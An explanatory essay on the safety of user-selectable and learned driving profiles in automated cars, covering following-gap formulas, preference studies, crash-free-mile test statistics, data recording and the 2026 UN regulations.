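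Choosing a braking rate is a policy decision about how much risk the people ahead should bear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, and that they can differ between people and machines and between dry and icy roads. UN Regulation 171 sets no minimum gap for driver assistance, so the manufacturer largely decides. A higher rate also affects the people behind, because a car that depends on braking at 6 m/s² gives them less time to react.

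Users shouldn't be able to change these values, even indirectly. A sporty profile that set the assumed braking to 6 m/s² instead of 4 would halve the gap while still satisfying the formula. *Drive My Way* has a similar weakness, since a user's instruction can loosen its time-to-collision threshold.

RSS also requires a car that is too close to the one ahead to brake, after its response time, at the guaranteed rate or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one ahead, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the model, including for cars driving toward each other in the same lane. These proofs show exactly which assumptions a safe gap depends on, but they can't establish that a car can brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road.

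### When the limits hold and people still get hurt

A constraint applies to the car's measurements, which can be wrong. The crosswalk rule begins with "if a pedestrian is present", so if the camera misses the pedestrian, the car satisfies the rule however it drives, and software that checks compliance would record the trajectory as safe. Chen and colleagues report a milder error of this kind in their risk calculation, which can misjudge the risk around a long truck because it mainly uses the front point of each vehicle.

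The rules can also be incomplete. *Drive My Way* measures safety by time to collision, which becomes infinite when two cars travel at the same speed. A car following 5 meters behind another at 108 km/h therefore gets the full value of the safety term until the front car brakes. Under RSS, that gap is too short at any of the braking rates in the table. A designer who tested the system only on cars approaching slower traffic might miss this problem.

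Even a good limit can become a target. If a user prefers a following gap shorter than the 39.1-meter minimum, the constrained design picks 39.1 meters, the closest permitted value. The software holds that gap for the whole trip, whereas a driver's own gap would vary and might often be longer. If the software's distance measurements are equally likely to be too high or too low, the true gap is below the minimum about half the time. Adding a buffer of two standard deviations of the measurement error cuts that to about 2 percent, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

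The same can happen with a limit that nobody wrote down. At Honda, the version that learned to make other cars brake less pulled out well ahead of approaching cars, as intended, but could end up very close behind the car in front. Its reward counted only braking, and the driver in front had no reason to brake. The filter still prevented collisions, but it didn't stop the software from getting that close.

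### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

Software can also satisfy every limit and still learn the wrong preference. Many systems learn by copying how their users drive. *STAGE* assumes that people expect an automated car to drive much as they do. *Drive My Way* includes a training stage that rewards the system only for matching the actions of recorded drivers, or scaled versions of those actions.

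*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each drove a 9.6-mile course and came back later to ride as a passenger while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that people wouldn't recognize their own driving.

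On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. Yet in each of the four tasks, 80 to 93 percent preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, and 46 to 67 percent were wrong about which style that was. One participant complained that a car left more room than they would have, even though the car was reproducing that participant's own driving.

The study was small, and the simulator didn't move, which may have affected how fast the rides felt. The preference for calmer driving was clear in two of the four tasks, but in another the average choice was slightly more aggressive than the participants' own driving.

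Later research doesn't all agree on the benefits of imitating the driver. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, write that studies converge on benefits, including greater comfort, though few had examined whether these vary with trust or the weather. But in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred a more automated system even though it changed lanes quite differently from how they did. The paper concludes that matching a driver's style may matter less than others had suggested. This is weak evidence about style, since those drivers may simply have liked not having to intervene.

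The case for copying is stronger for speed alone. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, 20 people chose comfortable speeds averaging 99 km/h when driving manually and 96 km/h with automation, which was not a statistically significant difference. People who chose higher speeds in one condition tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.89. In Basu and colleagues' study, the correlation between how defensively people drove and how defensively they thought they drove was only 0.40. People may be more aware of the speed they prefer than of how much room they leave when changing lanes.

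Much of the engineering research doesn't help settle the question. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* points out that earlier work on personalized cruise control usually measured how closely the system copied a driver, but not whether the driver was more satisfied.

Until there is better evidence, a car could use how its owner drives as a guide to speed within the legal limit, but learn the owner's preferences for gaps and lane changes from their reactions while the car is driving. Starting with a calmer style than the owner's would also be sensible. If it is too calm, the owner is bored for a few trips and can ask for a brisker one, whereas a car that starts out too aggressive puts other people at risk while it learns.

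## Testing and recording every permitted setting

When an owner chooses a faster driving style, the car drives in a way its maker has probably tested less than the default. An assessor, whether a government authority or the maker's own safety team, therefore needs evidence about each available setting. Suppose a car covers 3 million test miles without a crash, 98 percent of them in the default profile and 2 percent in the fastest. The fastest profile then has only 60,000 crash-free miles, too few to rule out a rate of almost 50 crashes per million miles.

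### What crash-free miles can prove

Statisticians call the calculation behind that figure the rule of three. If crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

probability of no crash = e^(−r × n)

This falls to 5 percent when r × n is about 3. After n crash-free miles, the 95 percent upper bound on the crash rate is therefore

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

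A maker needs 3 million crash-free miles to show that a profile crashes less than once per million miles, so testing five profiles separately takes 15 million. One crash raises the requirement for that profile to about 4.7 million miles. Deaths are rarer, so showing that one profile is no deadlier than the American average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles takes 250 million miles without a death.

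Testing five profiles also raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If all five actually average one crash per million miles, each has a 5 percent chance of completing its 3 million miles without a crash, and the chance that at least one does is 23 percent. Reducing that overall chance to 5 percent takes about 4.6 million miles per profile, or 23 million in total.

Separate controls multiply the testing required. Five speeds, four following gaps and three styles of lane change give 60 combinations, which would take 180 million miles to test at 3 million miles each. A learned profile can take any value in between, so nobody can test it for 3 million miles before its user drives with it. The maker can instead test the learning software on simulated owners. If it learns from 300 of them and none ends up with a car outside the limits, the share of owners who would is at most 3 ÷ 300,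 or 1 percent. This bound holds only if the simulated owners resemble the real ones.

### When one profile's evidence counts for another

The simplest way to reduce the test mileage is to assume that a more aggressive setting is never safer. Three million crash-free miles in the fastest profile would then cover all the milder ones. The assumption is reasonable for speed on a street with pedestrians, but less so for following distance and braking, where too much caution can cause crashes. It can also hide thresholds at which a system's behavior changes. Ford's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph, so tests at 60 mph would have been a poor guide to its safety at 70.

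Checking that a vehicle obeys a hard limit takes far fewer test miles than measuring its crash rate. An assessor can check a speed cap on a test track and measure a home robot's contact force on a bench. If the same filter blocks unsafe actions in every profile, the assessor can test it once by sending it deliberately reckless requests. This works only if the filter covers the hazards that matter and the car's sensors work equally well in every profile. A faster profile demands more of the sensors because the car has to recognize hazards from further away.

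Simulation is most useful for comparing profiles. Suppose a simulator runs all five profiles through the same situations and none crashes more than twice as often as the default. Six million crash-free road miles in the default profile would then put its crash rate below 0.5 per million miles and the other four below 1. Showing a rate below 1 for all five by road testing each separately would take 15 million miles. But if the fastest profile really crashes four times as often as the default, the road miles only put its rate below 2 per million, and the simulation has missed the difference.

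Sensors are a likely source of such errors. In the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB found that the Ford's system registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. A simulator that assumed the car detected everything perfectly would have let it brake much earlier, making 72 mph look safer than it was. UNECE lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in a separate effort to let virtual tests replace physical ones.

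Near misses are another substitute for crashes. If a profile has one every 10,000 miles, a million miles produce about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20 percent. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026, summarized by UNECE, tested warning signs of a crash on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. But the recordings are of human drivers, and comparing profiles by their near misses assumes that near misses turn into crashes equally often in each, which is doubtful when one profile is faster.

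### What to test first

Testers should start with the most aggressive permitted combination of settings, because a failure there can rule out many settings at once. Testing each control separately can miss that failure. For example, a car might react in 0.5 seconds and brake at 6 m/s² while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s².

| Speed | Chosen gap | Gap needed to avoid a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
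| 72 km/h | 1.0 s (20 m) | 18.3 m | Stops in time |
| 108 km/h | 1.5 s (45 m) | 33.8 m | Stops in time |
| 108 km/h | 1.0 s (30 m) | 33.8 m | Hits the car ahead |

The vehicle passes its tests with the short gap at the lower speed and with the longer gap at the higher speed, but it crashes when a user combines the short gap with the higher speed.

Tests should also cover changes of setting in the middle of a maneuver. A driver may switch from a hurried profile to a calm one when the car is halfway into the next lane. If the calm profile requires a larger gap, the car might abandon the lane change and swerve back, which could be more dangerous than finishing it. Five profiles allow 20 switches from one to another. Testing each switch at ten moments during a lane change takes 200 runs, which is easy in simulation and feasible on a track.

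The assessor should then hand the car to someone else and check whether it returns to a cautious default when it doesn't recognize the driver. The assessor should also check whether a factory reset erases what the car learned. Otherwise, a teenager who borrows a parent's car, or a stranger who buys it, may start out in a fast profile without having chosen it. Makers already know how to restore a default setting. According to the NTSB, Ford let drivers switch off emergency braking but turned it back on each time they started the car.

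Slow drift in learned behavior takes longer to find. If a car shortens its following gap by 1 percent a week to suit an impatient owner, a 2-second gap becomes 1.19 seconds after a year, although no single week changes it by more than 0.02 seconds. A check that compares each week only with the one before would miss this. The maker should compare current values with those it originally tested, and simulate thousands of trips with an owner who always pushes in the same direction. A hard minimum should stop the drift wherever it would endanger others.

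Software updates come last in this order only because each one restarts the sequence. If an update makes Standard faster, the miles Standard drove before the update are no longer evidence of how it drives. A thousand test cars each covering 100 miles a day would need 150 days to collect 15 million miles, and a maker may release several updates in that time. The maker therefore has to show what each update left unchanged and retest the rest.

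Testing every permitted setting is harder for end-to-end systems, because retraining the single neural network to improve one profile may alter the others. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group consider specific requirements for such systems. It said that how they work is hard to see, their behavior is hard to reproduce, and the causes of accidents are hard to find (UNECE).

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and slow improvements. This concern is partly justified for an update that fixes a braking fault, because delay leaves people exposed to the fault, but much less so for an update that makes a driving profile faster, which can wait.

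### Recording who chose what

Ford's recorders didn't store whether speed assistance was on, so the NTSB could only infer this for the Philadelphia crash and couldn't determine it for the San Antonio crash. The BlueCruise recorder kept only 2 seconds of data from before the Philadelphia crash, too little to establish when the car in front had swerved away, and it didn't capture the San Antonio crash at all. Reading the data required Ford's help, and Ford had to get a special tool from a supplier. Without Ford's help, the police could not have established that BlueCruise was on.

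No federal rule required Ford to record any of this. The board asked NHTSA to require records of when such systems are available, engaged or refuse to engage, along with driver alerts and faults. Those records would have settled whether BlueCruise was on, but the board's summary of the recommendation doesn't mention the speed tolerance a driver chose or the limit the car detected. For a car with adjustable behavior, the record needs at least the following:

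| What the car records | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Active profile, and when someone selected it | Hurry, selected 3 March | Whether the user chose the behavior |
| Learned values in force | Gap of 1.3 s, originally 2.0 s | How far learning had moved the car |
| Overrides | Accelerator pressed for 4 s | Whether the driver or the software set the speed |
| Detected speed limit and its source | 45 mph from camera, 55 from map | Whether the car misread the limit or exceeded it |
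| Software version | Version installed 1 March | Whether an update had redefined the profile |

The car should log a change of profile when it happens. A recorder that saves only the last few seconds before an impact would miss a switch to Hurry made ten minutes earlier.

### What the 2026 UN rules require

The rules for automated driving systems that governments adopted in June 2026 don't include a number like 3 million miles. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting told governments in March that the rules rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (UNECE). Under the January draft, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes, the maker must submit a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The maker must combine track tests, road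 tests and simulation, and show that it understands the simulator's limitations. Independent auditors must periodically review how the maker manages safety.

A safety case that claims a car is safe in every permitted profile needs evidence for each one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft never says how much validation is sufficient or how many scenarios a maker has to cover, and that such open-ended duties "effectively create an infinite test space". A continuous speed setting creates infinitely many cases, but the maker decides whether to offer one. Selling three fixed profiles with the same safety limits instead would leave less to test. Countries may also run their own confirmatory tests, and an assessor who does so would learn most from testing the profile that has been driven the fewest miles.

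The rules also require a data storage system. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of recommendations for this system lists time-stamped events, such as switching the driving system on or off, and continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around the time of a collision. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organization TRL, compares the storage system to an aircraft's black box and proposes using its data to explain near misses and emergency maneuvers as well as collisions. Neither description mentions the active profile or learned values, so a manufacturer could perhaps satisfy the rules without giving investigators that information.

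After sale, the maker must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities. This monitoring could eventually supply the evidence that testing can't. If 100,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles a year, a tenth of them in the fastest profile, they cover 3 million miles in that profile in about 11 days. But if cars in that profile crash 10 times per million miles, there will be about 30 crashes in those 11 days, some involving people who never agreed to take part. If the maker released the profile to 1,000 cars first, collecting the same mileage would take about three years, so monitoring can't replace testing before sale.

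Monitoring also depends on the maker knowing about crashes. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA, about 85 percent of the total from all automakers, while nine makers had reported fewer than ten each. The NTSB doubts that differences between the systems explain such a gap. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data its cars sent, whereas Ford's cars didn't notify the company when an airbag deployed. A maker that doesn't collect this information can therefore look safer than one that does. Comparing profiles would also require makers to report the miles driven in each.

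These UN rules don't cover driver assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD and Ford's BlueCruise, where users currently have most of the choice. UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, has its own sections on validation, monitoring and software identification (UNECE), but it doesn't bind makers selling in the United States. Even for automated driving, the binding version of the UN rules is still open to objections, and governments expect to vote on the guidance for assessors in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). If the United States decides it can't adopt the nonbinding version, it must give written notice of why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't turn the text into regulations.

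### Keeping the evidence without watching the driver

A year of profile changes and overrides, recorded with times and places, can reveal where a person sleeps, when they are late for work and how impatient they are. An insurer might use this record to raise their premium, and an injured pedestrian's lawyer could use it in court. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the UN draft would give "authorized entities" access to recorded data without defining who they are or what legal process they need. It also worries about making location data available through the car's entertainment screen.

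The companies have their own interest in this, since in the same comments they ask for protection against the use of internal safety analyses in lawsuits. But the privacy concern is real, and it can affect safety. A driver who fears being recorded may choose a calmer profile, which helps everyone nearby, or may switch the system off and speed manually.

Most of the evidence in the table can be collected without keeping a detailed record of the driver's life. The car can keep detailed data in its own memory, overwrite it every few minutes and save it only after a collision or a near miss. To detect drift, it can store the learned values once a week and discard the data from the trips it learned them from. Six values a week come to 312 a year, and none of them includes a location. For monitoring, the maker needs totals for each profile and type of road, such as miles driven and hard stops,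 and it can combine these across many cars before anyone looks at them.

Some access rules can differ by user. UN guidance proposals would let people see on the car's display when the automated system was switched on or off, but would restrict access to the exact times to protect personal data (UNECE). This restriction makes sense in a shared car, where one household member could otherwise track another.

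A car should record crashes whether or not its owner consents, because a pedestrian may need the record to prove what happened. Consent is a reasonable requirement for product research, and Ford's cars sent driving data to the company only if the owner agreed. An owner should be able to erase learned preferences before selling the car, but neither the owner nor the maker should have access to the saved record of a crash until investigators have copied it.
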